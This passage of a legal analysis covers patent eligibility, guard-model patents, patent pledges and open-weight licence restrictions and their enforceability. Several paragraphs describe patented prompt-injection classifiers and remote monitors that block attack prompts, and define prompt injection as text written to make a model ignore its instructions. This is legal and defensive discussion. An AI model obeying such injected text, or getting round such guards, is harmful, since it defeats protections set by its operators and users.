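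In *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, a memorandum dated 5 December, Kim (2025) told examiners how to apply the decision. They check that the application describes an improvement in enough detail for a skilled person to recognise it, and then that the claim includes the steps that produce it. The memorandum's examples include several security inventions. Courts upheld claims to scanning for viruses, detecting suspicious network traffic and a particular technical arrangement for filtering web content. In *Intellectual Ventures v. Symantec* (2016), they rejected claims to an email filter because nothing in the claims corresponded to the advantages its owner described in court.

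The office has since encouraged applicants to submit evidence of eligibility. Rogitz (2026) reports in *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance* that the office's director updated its advice on sworn declarations on 30 April 2026. The office's appeal board has also accepted a technical advantage stated in the application, according to Fish & Richardson's *PTAB Reverses 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework*. But examiners still consider some safety applications abstract. One examiner rejected claims to a defence against prompt injection (text written to make a model ignore its instructions), according to office correspondence reproduced on the site Prosecution Insights. The examiner reasoned that a person could mentally separate the portions of an input and disregard some of them, and that the claims did not require any particular kind of model.

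Courts do not have to follow the office's guidance, and the Supreme Court has not changed the Federal Circuit's approach. *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that the Court refused two more petitions about computer-related inventions on 16 November 2026. A developer may therefore obtain a patent on a guard model and have a court invalidate it the first time the developer sues. An eligible invention must also be non-obvious, and the Desjardins claims remained rejected as obvious, according to Morrison Foerster's *USPTO Director Signals Support for AI Patent Eligibility*. Safety inventors may find that requirement harder to meet than most, because researchers in the field publish so many of their methods.

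### What guardrail patents cover

In March 2025, the security company HiddenLayer received a US patent titled *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier*. The patent's claims are much narrower than its title. The main claim covers a monitor that runs remotely from the protected model and receives data about each prompt. The monitor must use several classifiers, at least two of them trained on different types of attack. If they detect an attack, the system must keep the prompt from the model and choose its response according to the type of attack. Otherwise, it passes the prompt to the model.

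All three of the patent's independent claims require the remote monitor and the group of classifiers. Running one downloaded guard model on the same machine as the main model therefore seems to fall outside them. A company that sells a hosted filtering service has more reason to read them carefully. The patent's description also discusses monitors installed beside the model, but those passages do not widen the claims.

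The abstract of *GenAI prompt injection classifier training using prompt attack structures* describes training a classifier to serve as a guard model, using examples made by inserting harmless and malicious content into fixed places in a set of attack templates. *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis* describes a guard that instead inspects the intermediate results a model computes while processing a prompt, which may combine text with images or other material. Open weights make this inspection easy because anyone who runs the model can read those results, while an API customer normally cannot.

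### What "patent pending" gives its owner

"Patent pending" means that an application has been filed and the patent office has not yet granted or finally disposed of it. A pending application gives the applicant no power to stop others from using the method. It may fail, or the applicant may narrow its claims until they no longer cover what others are doing. Prosecution Insights' *Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Safety* (2026) shows that by May 2026 an examiner had issued a final rejection of an application by the company Trustwise, on the ground that its claims were obvious. An applicant can still appeal a final rejection or pay for further examination, so an application can be pending even after an examiner has rejected it.

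A user of a method marked "patent pending" can still owe money later if the patent is granted. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the earliest filing date. Once the patent is granted, the owner can claim a reasonable royalty for use between publication and grant from anyone who actually knew about the published application, provided the claims in the application and the patent are substantially the same. A model card that says only "patent pending", with no application number, is weak evidence that its readers knew what the application contained. European countries also offer some compensation for use after publication.

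The filing date behind the notice also matters, because US law gives inventors a year to file after they disclose an invention, while the European Patent Office has no general grace period. A developer that posts a full technical description with its weights and applies afterwards may still get a US patent but lose its chance of a European one. If it never applied, US law forbids it to write "patent pending" to deceive the public.

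### OpenAI's pledge

A developer can also promise not to enforce its patents. OpenAI pledged on 11 October 2024 to use its patents only defensively, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). The promise in OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) ends if the other party threatens or brings a claim against the company, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

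The last condition, which concerns harm to OpenAI, is the main problem. MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), a law firm's commentary, objects to the breadth of the exceptions. A competitor that takes customers from OpenAI harms it in the ordinary sense of the word, and the company could say the same of a researcher who publishes a way around its filters. Crouch (2024), in *The Substance of OpenAI’s Patent Pledge?*, compares OpenAI's pledge to Tesla's 2014 pledge, which also attracted attention and left many questions open, and suspects that OpenAI's may be mostly public relations.

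A vague patent pledge can still have legal effects. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, a legal article, examines the company's pledge in light of *Moderna v Pfizer/BioNTech*, the first judgment on what such promises mean and whether they bind. Moderna had said it would not enforce its vaccine patents during the pandemic. The English High Court accepted that this permitted its rivals' use for a time, but allowed Moderna to withdraw the promise for the future. A firm that builds a business on OpenAI's pledge runs the risk that OpenAI might also withdraw it. People who use gpt-oss-safeguard depend on the pledge much less, because OpenAI released that model under Apache 2.0, which includes its own patent licence.

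### Patent terms in three licences

The licences below treat patents differently, although developers describe them all as permissive. NVIDIA (2025) wrote the third licence for its own models, and the table uses the version dated 24 October 2025.

| Term | Apache 2.0 (2004) | MIT | NVIDIA Open Model License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent permission | Express, from each contributor | No mention of patents | No mention of patents in the grant, but it allows making, using, selling and importing |
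| Patents covered | Those that a contribution necessarily infringes, alone or with the work it was added to | Unstated | Unstated |
| Lawsuits that end rights | Patent suits alleging that the work infringes | None | Patent or copyright suits alleging that the model or a derivative infringes |
| Rights that end | Patent licence for that work | None | All licences for that model or derivative |
| Implied licences | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |

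Apache 2.0 has the clearest patent grant, but it covers only patent claims that the contribution *necessarily* infringes, either alone or in combination with the licensed work. Suppose a developer holds a patent on a system that combines a main model, a guard model and a program that blocks flagged answers. If it releases only the guard model under Apache 2.0, the weights alone do not infringe the patent, and the main model is not part of the licensed work. The express grant may therefore not cover using the guard model in such a system, which is why people download it. A user would then have to rely on the argument, which is a good one, that the developer gave implied permission by publishing a tool with no other purpose.

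The Apache licence was written with software in mind. It defines the "Work" as a work of authorship, and weights may have no author in the legal sense. A court would be unlikely to let a developer who had applied the licence to its weights escape its own patent grant on that ground.

The MIT licence permits people "to deal in the Software without restriction", including to use it and sell copies. "Use" and "sell" are also acts that a patent restricts, which supports reading the text as a patent licence even though it never mentions patents. Even without that reading, US courts sometimes infer a licence so that an owner cannot take back what it has already granted. It is easy to infer permission to run the original model, but less clear whether that permission covers a heavily modified version or a patent the developer bought later. OpenMDW, a newer permissive licence written for models, avoids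 some of this doubt by expressly mentioning patents.

The NVIDIA grant also leaves out the word "patent", but it lists almost every act that the US patent statute reserves to patent holders, and its definition of the model includes "algorithms". It is harder to argue that the licence grants any further rights, because under section 2.4 NVIDIA grants no other right "by implication, estoppel or otherwise".

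The litigation clause in NVIDIA's licence is much stricter than Apache 2.0's. Suppose a music publisher uses an NVIDIA model and sues another company for hosting it, claiming that the weights contain its songs. Under section 2.1, the publisher loses its licence to the model on the day it files the suit, even though NVIDIA is not a defendant. Under Apache 2.0, a copyright suit would not affect the publisher's licence, and a patent suit would end only its patent licence. NVIDIA's clause does not block the suit, and it mainly discourages companies that rely on the model, since a publisher with no use for the model can ignore it. The clause was already in the version of 14 June 2024. The later version added a term that ends a user's rights if they weaken safety guardrails without a suitable replacement.

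None of these licences protects a user from third parties' patent or copyright claims. If a downloaded guard model used the method described in HiddenLayer's patent claims, the developer's licence would give the user no defence.

### An invented example: a guard model marked "patent pending"

Suppose a fictional US firm, Tarnfield, posts the weights of a guard model with a card that reads "patent pending, all rights reserved". It has applied for a US patent on a method in which a guard scores each sentence while the main model is still writing, and stops the answer once the score passes a set limit. The table covers only US patent law. Copyright law and the hosting site's terms apply separately, and the grant of the patent does not change them.

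| Act | Before the grant | After the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the weights | No infringement | No infringement of a claim to the method; perhaps of a claim to a storage device or system |
| Running the guard as intended | No infringement, but perhaps a royalty later | Infringement, unless Tarnfield gave implied permission |
| Rebuilding the method and running it | No infringement, but perhaps a royalty later | Infringement, even with no copying |
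| Redistributing the weights | No infringement | Perhaps liability for encouraging others to infringe |

Until a patent is granted, "patent pending" is only a warning. A cautious user would ask Tarnfield for the application number and read the claims once the patent office publishes them. A small change may be enough to avoid the claims. For example, a guard that scores only the complete answer does not carry out Tarnfield's method.

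From the day the patent is granted, everyone who runs the method needs permission, including people who downloaded the model earlier. They can argue that Tarnfield implicitly gave permission by posting a file that has no other use. The phrase "All rights reserved" counts against them but, as in copyright, does not rule out implied permission. A court might find that the permission covers testing the model but not building it into a paid product.

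A rival that wrote and trained its own guard is in a worse position on patents than the people who downloaded Tarnfield's. It has no copyright problem because it copied nothing, but it also has no file from Tarnfield from which to infer permission. In copyright, by contrast, independent work is usually the safest course.

Redistributing model weights does not carry out a patented method, so it does not directly infringe a method claim. US law also makes people liable for selling a component designed for an infringing use, but giving away a file is not clearly a sale. The bigger risk is being sued for inducing infringement, which requires that the person knew about the patent and meant others to infringe it. Someone who mirrors thousands of models without reading their model cards probably meets neither requirement, but a developer who posts weights with instructions for running the patented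 method might meet both.

### Studying an invention and using it as a tool

US patent law has only a very narrow exception for research. The physicist John Madey held patents on laser equipment in a laboratory at Duke University, and he sued the university for continuing to use the equipment after he left. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Federal Circuit limited the experimental use defence to acts "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". Duke's nonprofit status was not enough to qualify its research, because research was part of the university's business and helped it educate students and attract grants. A separate exception protects work towards drug approval, but it does not cover guard models.

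European laws give more freedom to people who investigate the invention itself. Section 60(5) of the UK Patents Act 1977 exempts private, non-commercial acts, and separately exempts experiments relating to the subject matter of the invention. German law and the agreement that created Europe's Unified Patent Court have similar rules. The experiment may have a commercial aim. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a company to run clinical trials on a patented drug because the trials were meant to produce new knowledge about the drug.

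The exception generally covers research *on* an invention, not research *with* it. If a German laboratory tests whether Tarnfield's method misses threats written in dialect, it is studying the invention. If it runs the same guard to clean a dataset for an unrelated study, it is using the invention as a tool and would generally need a licence. Belgium also exempts scientific work with a patented invention. In the United States, both uses would probably infringe a granted patent, even at a university.

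In *Monsanto v Stauffer* (1985), the English Court of Appeal held that the UK patent exception for experiments can cover trials meant to discover something unknown or test a hypothesis, but not trials meant to show a third party, such as a regulator, that a product works. An auditor looking for unknown failures in a guard model therefore has a better claim to the exception than one who repeats a standard test to certify the model for a customer.

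## Use restrictions in open-weight licences

Developers that publish weights seldom reserve every right and more often grant a broad licence with restrictions on use. These restrictions may target harmful purposes, commercial use in general, large businesses, competing models or users in particular places, and many licences combine several of them. A court might not enforce every restriction against a person who downloads the weights, but any dispute would start from the licence's text.

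### Harmful purposes

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, list forbidden purposes in the licence itself. BigScience, the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, published such licences in 2022, and the image model Stable Diffusion was released under a version called CreativeML Open RAIL-M. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares that licence's restrictions with those on Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen. All five sets forbid breaking the law, harming others or infringing their rights, and deceiving people. Stable Diffusion's licence also restricts some medical and legal uses and some uses of personal data.

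Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) has a longer list of prohibited uses. Many are already crimes, such as terrorism, human trafficking and fraud. The policy also forbids some lawful work, including military and espionage uses, weapon development, and the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity company that wants to use Llama to help manage the city of Burlington's grid. The policy forbids this whatever certificates the company holds, but the company may use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid. Meta considers requests for exceptions case by case.

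Other licences have shorter lists of prohibited uses or none. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, prohibits five uses in the licence for its June 2026 model M3, including "any military purpose". The July 2026 licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has no such list and only requires users to comply with applicable laws and regulations.

### Non-commercial use only

Some developers let people study and adapt a model but not earn money from it. Cohere, a Canadian developer, uses a non-commercial Creative Commons licence with an acceptable-use addendum. For its M2.7 model, released in April 2026, MiniMax (2026) prohibits "Any Commercial Use of the Software or any derivative work thereof" without its prior written authorisation.

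The scope of such a ban depends on what "commercial" means. MiniMax's later licence for M3 defines it as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". That clearly covers a paid chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers a company that tests the model before choosing a supplier, or a university laboratory whose work a company pays for. Some developers complained that the definition was vague, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese business news article whose title means roughly "Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free".

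### Business size

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), dated 5 April 2025, gives no rights to a company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in March 2025, the calendar month before the release. Such a company has to request a licence, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". A company that passes 700 million users later can keep using the model without asking, but one that was above the limit in March 2025 still needs Meta's permission even if its audience shrinks. Meta used the same threshold in the Llama 2 licence of July 2023, and Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals.

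Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 sets a revenue test that applies only to groups offering "Model as a Service", which means giving third parties access to run or fine-tune a language model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Building a model into one feature of an app does not count, and neither does merely relaying requests to models that others host. If a licensee or any affiliate is in this business, and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the licensee must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Internal use is exempt.

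Huxiu gives two examples. A start-up that earns $19 million a year, all of it from selling access to models, can sell access to K3 without an agreement. A cloud company with revenue of $10 billion needs an agreement as soon as it starts to offer K3 to its customers, even if K3 has not yet earned it any money, because the test does not depend on how much of the revenue comes from K3.

Revenue growth of just over 5% would take the start-up past $20 million. Because the 12 months can begin at any time, it cannot wait for the end of a financial year to check its total. If a parent company with $2 million in revenue buys it, the group's total becomes $21 million, which also ends the exemption. The licence does not define "affiliates", so a start-up with a large outside investor may not know whose revenue to add.

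Under the licence, a group that sells access to any AI model, not just K3, needs an agreement to use K3 commercially if the group's revenue over 12 months exceeds $20 million. A cloud company of that size that hosts only other developers' models would therefore need an agreement to put K3 inside a paid writing app. A software company of the same size with no hosting business would not. It would only have to display the name "Kimi K3" in the app if the app had more than 100 million monthly users or earned more than $20 million in a single month.

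Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the revenue threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. That may be right for American hosts, but Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of model access in China, earned only about $7.7 million in 2025. In China the clause mainly affects the cloud divisions of large technology companies. Moonshot appears to want a share of their income. Huxiu cites Reuters reports that Moonshot has a commercial agreement with the American host DigitalOcean, was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August 2026, and sought up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services.

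Interconnected also points out a legal side effect of signing a contract with Moonshot. An American host that does so is plainly doing business with a Chinese company, and the US government has clearer powers over that. Simply downloading a Chinese model is arguably only receiving information, which the government may lack the power to block.

MiniMax and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, set different conditions. The terms of MiniMax's M3 licence depend on the yearly revenue of the products that use the model. Below $20 million, a commercial user must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send a one-time notice by email. Above $20 million, it needs written authorisation. Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max applies to groups with revenue above $50 million over 12 months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* and Huxiu. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next,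 released on 26 August 2026, uses a new Qwen Community License 1.0, which has no revenue threshold for hosts. The table applies the four licences to the two companies in Huxiu's example, assuming that each sells access to the licensed model.

| Licence (all 2026) | Start-up, $19 million in group revenue | Cloud company, $10 billion in group revenue, first sales |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No agreement needed | Agreement needed |
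| MiniMax M3 | Display and one-time notice | Display and one-time notice until product revenue passes $20 million a year |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No separate licence needed | Separate licence needed |
| Qwen Community License 1.0 | Separate licence needed | Separate licence needed |

The cloud company's position under the M3 licence depends on what counts as the product, which the licence does not clearly define. If the product is the new M3 service, its revenue starts from zero, but if it is the whole platform on which the company sells dozens of models, revenue probably passed $20 million long ago.

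### Competing models

A developer may worry that others will use its model to train a rival. In a technique called distillation, a smaller model learns from training examples written by a larger one and picks up some of its abilities. Large models can write these examples cheaply. In the Llama 2 licence, Meta forbade people to use the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 and models derived from it. A company that had Llama 2 write 10,000 practice questions and trained its own chatbot on them would have broken this term.

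Llama 3 came with the same ban, but Meta dropped it three months later in the Llama 3.1 licence, dated 23 July 2024. Mitchell compares the two licences in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. Meta kept a naming rule in the 3.1 licence and again in the one for Llama 4. Anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and then distributes it must put "Llama" at the start of its name. This is a light burden for a hobbyist, but a serious competitor is unlikely to want to sell a flagship model under Meta's brand.

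MiniMax once used almost the same ban as Llama 2 and a threshold of 100 million monthly users, but its M3 licence has neither. Alibaba now protects its products instead of its models. Under the Qwen Community License 1.0, a company that offers an "AI Work Assistant", meaning a standalone product mainly for coding or office work, needs a separate licence before it uses the model commercially. The licence lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. A translation tool or a shopping assistant falls outside the definition, so the clause blocks little besides direct competition with Alibaba.

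### Place

Meta's policy for Llama 4 also withholds the rights to any multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so the restriction applies to both.

The rule depends on where a company has its main office. According to Meta's FAQ, an American company may have its EU staff build a product on Llama 4 and then sell it in the EU. A French start-up may not build the same product, although its employees may use the American one.

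MiniMax went further with H3, a 2026 video model whose licence excludes the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. According to Huxiu, a MiniMax employee attributed the American exclusion to a copyright suit by Hollywood studios, while the company cited changing regulation in the other places. Organisations there can apply for a licence if they promise to take compliance measures. The exclusions seem designed to keep MiniMax away from particular courts and regulators rather than to prevent harm by users.

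### How a policy becomes part of a licence

Meta lists the forbidden uses of Llama 4 in an acceptable use policy, separate from the licence file. Section 1.b.iv of the licence agreement requires users to follow the policy, gives its web address, and includes the phrase "is hereby incorporated by reference into this Agreement", which makes the policy part of the contract. A user who breaks the policy therefore also breaks the licence. Meta may then terminate the licence, after which the user must delete the model.

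Someone who reads only the licence file can miss important restrictions. Since Llama 3.2, for instance, the EU exclusion has appeared only in Meta's policies. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (25 September 2024) grants a "worldwide" licence and does not mention that the policy withdraws part of that grant for EU users.

Incorporation by reference also creates a versioning problem, because a developer can edit the web page containing the policy after people have downloaded the model. Meta reduced this problem by giving the policies for Llama 3, 3.1 and later releases their own addresses. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, incorporate a policy at one address shared by all those models. If Google changed that page, it might be unclear which version applied to someone who downloaded Gemma 2 in 2024.

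MiniMax prints its prohibited uses in an appendix to the M3 licence, so the list is in the file people download. The drafting is flawed, however, because the licence grants permission "subject to the following conditions" and numbers them, but the appendix comes after the warranty disclaimer and is not one of the numbered items.

### How restrictions reach fine-tuned models

People who download a popular model often fine-tune it and publish the result, and others may then adapt that version. A restriction that applied only to the original files would soon lose most of its effect. Developers therefore require anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the terms as well.

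Google's terms for the older Gemma models are the fullest example of this method. If Ana fine-tunes Gemma 3 and publishes her version, she must include Google's use restrictions in her own terms as "an enforceable provision", tell recipients about the restrictions and give them a copy of Google's agreement. She must also mark the files she changed and include a notice file. If Ben then compresses Ana's model and publishes the result, he has the same duties, although he never dealt with Google. Both may add their own terms if these do not conflict with Google's.

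The other licences do this more briefly. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement*, one of the custom licences Alibaba used before it moved to Apache 2.0, requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to give recipients a copy of the agreement. The Llama licence has a similar requirement. Kimi K3's threshold applies to the model "or its derivative works", so a large host cannot avoid it by fine-tuning K3 first.

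Distilled models are harder to classify, because a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs contains none of that model's weights. Google counts such a model as a "Model Derivative" if the purpose was to make it perform similarly to Gemma, and all the use restrictions then apply to it. Meta accepts in its FAQ that a model trained on synthetic data from Llama may not be based on Llama, and requires only that the model's name include "Llama". A developer who wants to release a distilled model without any ban on harmful uses would therefore find it easier to use Llama 4 than Gemma 3.

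Someone who fine-tunes a model cannot remove the base model's licence terms by releasing the result under a more permissive licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned several Llama and Qwen models on the outputs of its R1 model and released them under the MIT licence. As Chae and colleagues note, the licences of the base models still apply to these versions. A user who sees only "MIT" on the Llama-based versions would not know about Meta's 700-million-user limit.

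Use restrictions depend on everyone who redistributes a model passing on the licence terms. Meta asks people who want to download Llama 4 from its own Hugging Face page for their full legal name, date of birth and organisation, and shows them the licence (*Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, 2025). Someone who downloads a third-party adaptation may not be asked for these details or shown the licence. Jewitt and colleagues found that even the simple notices of permissive licences are mostly lost between a model and the applications that use it, and use restrictions have to be passed on through the same chain.

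### How common the restrictions are

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They recorded each model's licence and whether its documentation referred to an acceptable use policy. They also searched the model cards for safety terms from 12 lists, which they based on a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

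Of the 500 models, 498 had a model card and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy. Of these, 89 had custom licences that include a policy, such as the Llama licence and the RAILs, and the other 17 were Gemma models. Google's terms incorporate Gemma's policy by reference, so in practice it works like Meta's, although Chae and colleagues describe it in one place as standalone.

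Another 307 models (61.4%) had permissive licences, 223 of them Apache 2.0 and 63 MIT. This category is a little broad because it includes ten models under NVIDIA's licence, which has a term on guardrails, and eight under Creative Commons licences, a family that includes non-commercial versions. Apache, MIT and BSD licences alone cover 288 models (57.6%).

The keyword results are much less trustworthy. The study counts 256 cards as mentioning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but its word list for that category includes every word that begins with "capabilit". A card that mentions a model's "impressive capabilities" is therefore counted, and the same phrase also counts towards information security. "Environment" counts towards environmental impact, although model cards often use the word for a software set-up, and "synthetic", which usually describes training data, counts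 towards obscene and abusive content. The study also reports that 75.2% of the models have "safety-specific fields". If that figure comes from the same search, as seems likely, the true share is probably much lower.

These errors may affect the comparison between developers less, since they occur in everyone's cards. Chae and colleagues found that Meta's and Google's cards contained more of the listed words than Qwen's, and that a model's popularity barely predicted how many its card contained. Longer cards contain more words of every kind, though, so part of the difference between developers may just be length.

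### Apache 2.0 beside a usage policy

Qwen models make up 19.2% of the 500 models, and their licences are permissive, mostly Apache 2.0. Alibaba published a Usage Policy for Qwen on its website in 2025, which restricts harmful, unlawful and deceptive uses as well as some high-risk ones. Chae and colleagues left this policy out of their count because neither the licences nor the model cards mention it. Including it would have raised the share of models with an acceptable use policy from 21.2% to about 40%.

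They were right to leave it out. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and modify the work. Section 4 lists what people must do when they redistribute it, and complying with a policy elsewhere on the developer's website is not on the list. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence leaves no room for limits set by such a policy and often overrides them. They also rely on section 9, which they read as saying that users need not accept the licence. That section is about warranties that a redistributor chooses to offer, but their argument holds up without it.

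They see the combination as a source of legal ambiguity, but the policy's contents suggest a simpler reading, in which it is a set of rules for the hosted service and at most a request to people who download the weights. According to their comparison, the policy covers platform abuse and the protection of minors, and its penalties include warnings and removal. Alibaba can impose those penalties only on people who use Qwen on its servers.

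A cautious company might still hesitate, because Alibaba has never said that the policy does not apply to the weights. One sentence in the model card would settle whether it does. To bind people who download the model, Alibaba would have to write the policy into the licence, which would then no longer be plain Apache 2.0.

### From custom licences to Apache, and partly back

In 2023 and 2024, many of the best-known open-weight models had custom licences. Meta set the example with Llama 2 in July 2023. The Chinese developer Zhipu released the first version of ChatGLM-6B for non-commercial research only, and Alibaba required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for permission to use its first Qwen model. Google wrote its own terms for Gemma in 2024.

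Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, trace the 2025 shift to permissive licences to DeepSeek, which had published V3 under a custom licence but then released R1 under MIT. Many Chinese developers moved to MIT or Apache 2.0 that year, including Zhipu, which adopted MIT with GLM-4.5. In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT text with one added paragraph, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, which required only that very large products display the model's name. Meta, however, kept its custom terms for Llama 4. The January 2026 survey by Chae and colleagues therefore describes the market just after most of this shift and before the next change.

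In 2026 the two groups changed places. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on 2 April, the first Gemma models with that licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says developers can build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", and Google's own earlier terms fit that description. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 on 10 August, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives the same licence. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta has also promised an open version of a second model, whose licence will show whether Glimmer was an exception.

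Over the same months, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax introduced their revenue thresholds. MiniMax's threshold relaxed its terms, since its M2.7 licence two months earlier had required permission for all commercial use. For GLM-5.3, Zhipu replaced the MIT licence with a custom one that requires the very largest hosts to pass a security review.

Brand and Lambert describe this as Western developers opening up while Chinese developers at the frontier become more restrictive. Model size explains at least part of the difference. Google's Gemma 4 has at most 31 billion parameters (weights) and Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which is about the same size as the Google and Meta models, is also under Apache 2.0. So small models tend to be free of restrictions wherever they come from. Moonshot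 and Alibaba stand out because they publish the weights of their largest models, and they attach conditions to those models.

The reason is probably money. A 2.8-trillion-parameter model is too big for most users to run themselves, so they pay a host, and under MIT or Apache the host owes the developer nothing. Huxiu compares the new terms to those of MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, software companies that changed their licences from 2018 onwards because cloud companies were selling their open-source products as services. DeepSeek has taken a different approach. On 13 August 2026 it released new weights for its V4-Pro model under MIT and, the same day, raised the peak price of output on its own API from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. It is betting that other hosts cannot run the model as cheaply.

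Limits on harmful uses have become rarer in new licences. Kimi K3's licence and the Qwen Community License 1.0 require users to obey the law, and their other terms are commercial. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, so Google and Meta dropped the lists that came with Gemma 3 and Llama 4 when they moved to it. The electricity company in Burlington that may not use Llama 4 to manage its grid may use Muse Glimmer for the same job.

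## Whether a use restriction binds the person who downloads the weights

Suppose the electricity company in Burlington uses Llama 4 to run its grid, though Meta's policy forbids it, and Meta sues in a US court. Meta would need either a right in the weights or an agreement with the company. It would have to show that the restriction covers what the company did, that it binds the company, and that no other law overrides it. It would also need a remedy worth the cost of the case. The company would have to defeat only one of these points.

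The wording is clear in this example because Meta's policy names critical infrastructure. Vaguer terms are harder to enforce because courts often read an unclear standard term against the party that wrote it. A company that only tested a "non-commercial" model before choosing a supplier would therefore have a fair defence. The other points are difficult for developers however well they draft the licence.

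### Conditions and covenants

A developer with a copyright would rather sue for infringement than for breach of contract, because infringement does not depend on an agreement and usually brings stronger remedies. But breaking a licence term is not always infringement. A condition limits the permission itself, so someone who ignores it copies without permission. A covenant is a promise, and someone who breaks it still has permission to copy, so the licensor can sue only for breach of contract.

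The leading US case on open-source conditions is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for model railways, and a company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes. The trial judge treated the notice terms as covenants and refused an injunction. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the licence called its terms conditions and allowed copying "provided that" users kept to them. A company that removed the notices could therefore be infringing copyright.

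*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) limits when breaking a licence term infringes copyright. MDY sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, which Blizzard's terms forbade. Blizzard argued that players who used the bot exceeded their licence and infringed its copyright each time the game loaded into memory. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the ban was only a covenant (a contractual promise). Breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the user exceeds the permission in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by making the licence conditional on avoiding it.

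Under these cases, Meta's requirement that redistributors pass on its agreement looks like a condition, since it concerns distribution. The ban on using Llama to run a power grid looks more like the ban on bots. Running Llama copies the weights into memory, but playing the game also copied software into memory, and that did not help Blizzard. Payment terms may be different, because the Ninth Circuit suggested in a footnote that someone who keeps using software without paying for it might infringe. That would help Moonshot against a large host that offers Kimi K3 without the required agreement.

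If a user breaks a promise in the licence, the developer can also terminate it, so that any further copying is infringement. Meta's terms allow it to terminate after a breach, and the user then has no permission to make more copies.

All of this assumes that copyright protects the weights, which is doubtful in the United States. If it does not, nobody needs permission to copy them, so a condition on that permission has no effect and the developer could not rely on *Jacobsen*. A covenant could still be enforceable, because people can make binding promises about things the other side does not own, but it would bind only those who agreed to it.

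### Clicking to accept and merely seeing a link

Chae and colleagues point out that an open-source licence works as a public grant of copyright permission, so it does not depend on the user's agreement. An acceptable use policy does depend on that agreement, unless a court treats it like the licence inside a sealed software box, which buyers accept by opening and using the product.

US courts look at how the website presents its terms. If users must click a button to accept the terms (clickwrap), courts generally find a contract, whether or not the users read them. If the site only links to the terms (browsewrap), courts usually find no contract unless the user knew of them or could hardly have missed them. Pages that put a notice beside a sign-in button fall "somewhere in the middle", as the Ninth Circuit put it in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), which Henderson and Lemley cite.

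Two older cases involved web pages similar to a model download page. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people clicked a button to download free software, and the licence terms appeared only if they scrolled down. The court held that they had not agreed to the terms, because the page did not make clear that clicking "download" meant accepting them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the bookseller linked to its terms on every page of its site, close to the buttons a customer had to press, but the court in that case also held that the customer had not agreed to them.

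A company can still accept terms without clicking on them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a business queried a database every day and admitted that it knew the terms. The court held the business to them even though they appeared only after each query. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal court in California let a contract claim based on an open-source licence proceed, partly because the defendant had publicly stated that it used the software under that licence. A company that names "Llama 4 Community License" in its documentation would have similar difficulty denying that it had agreed.

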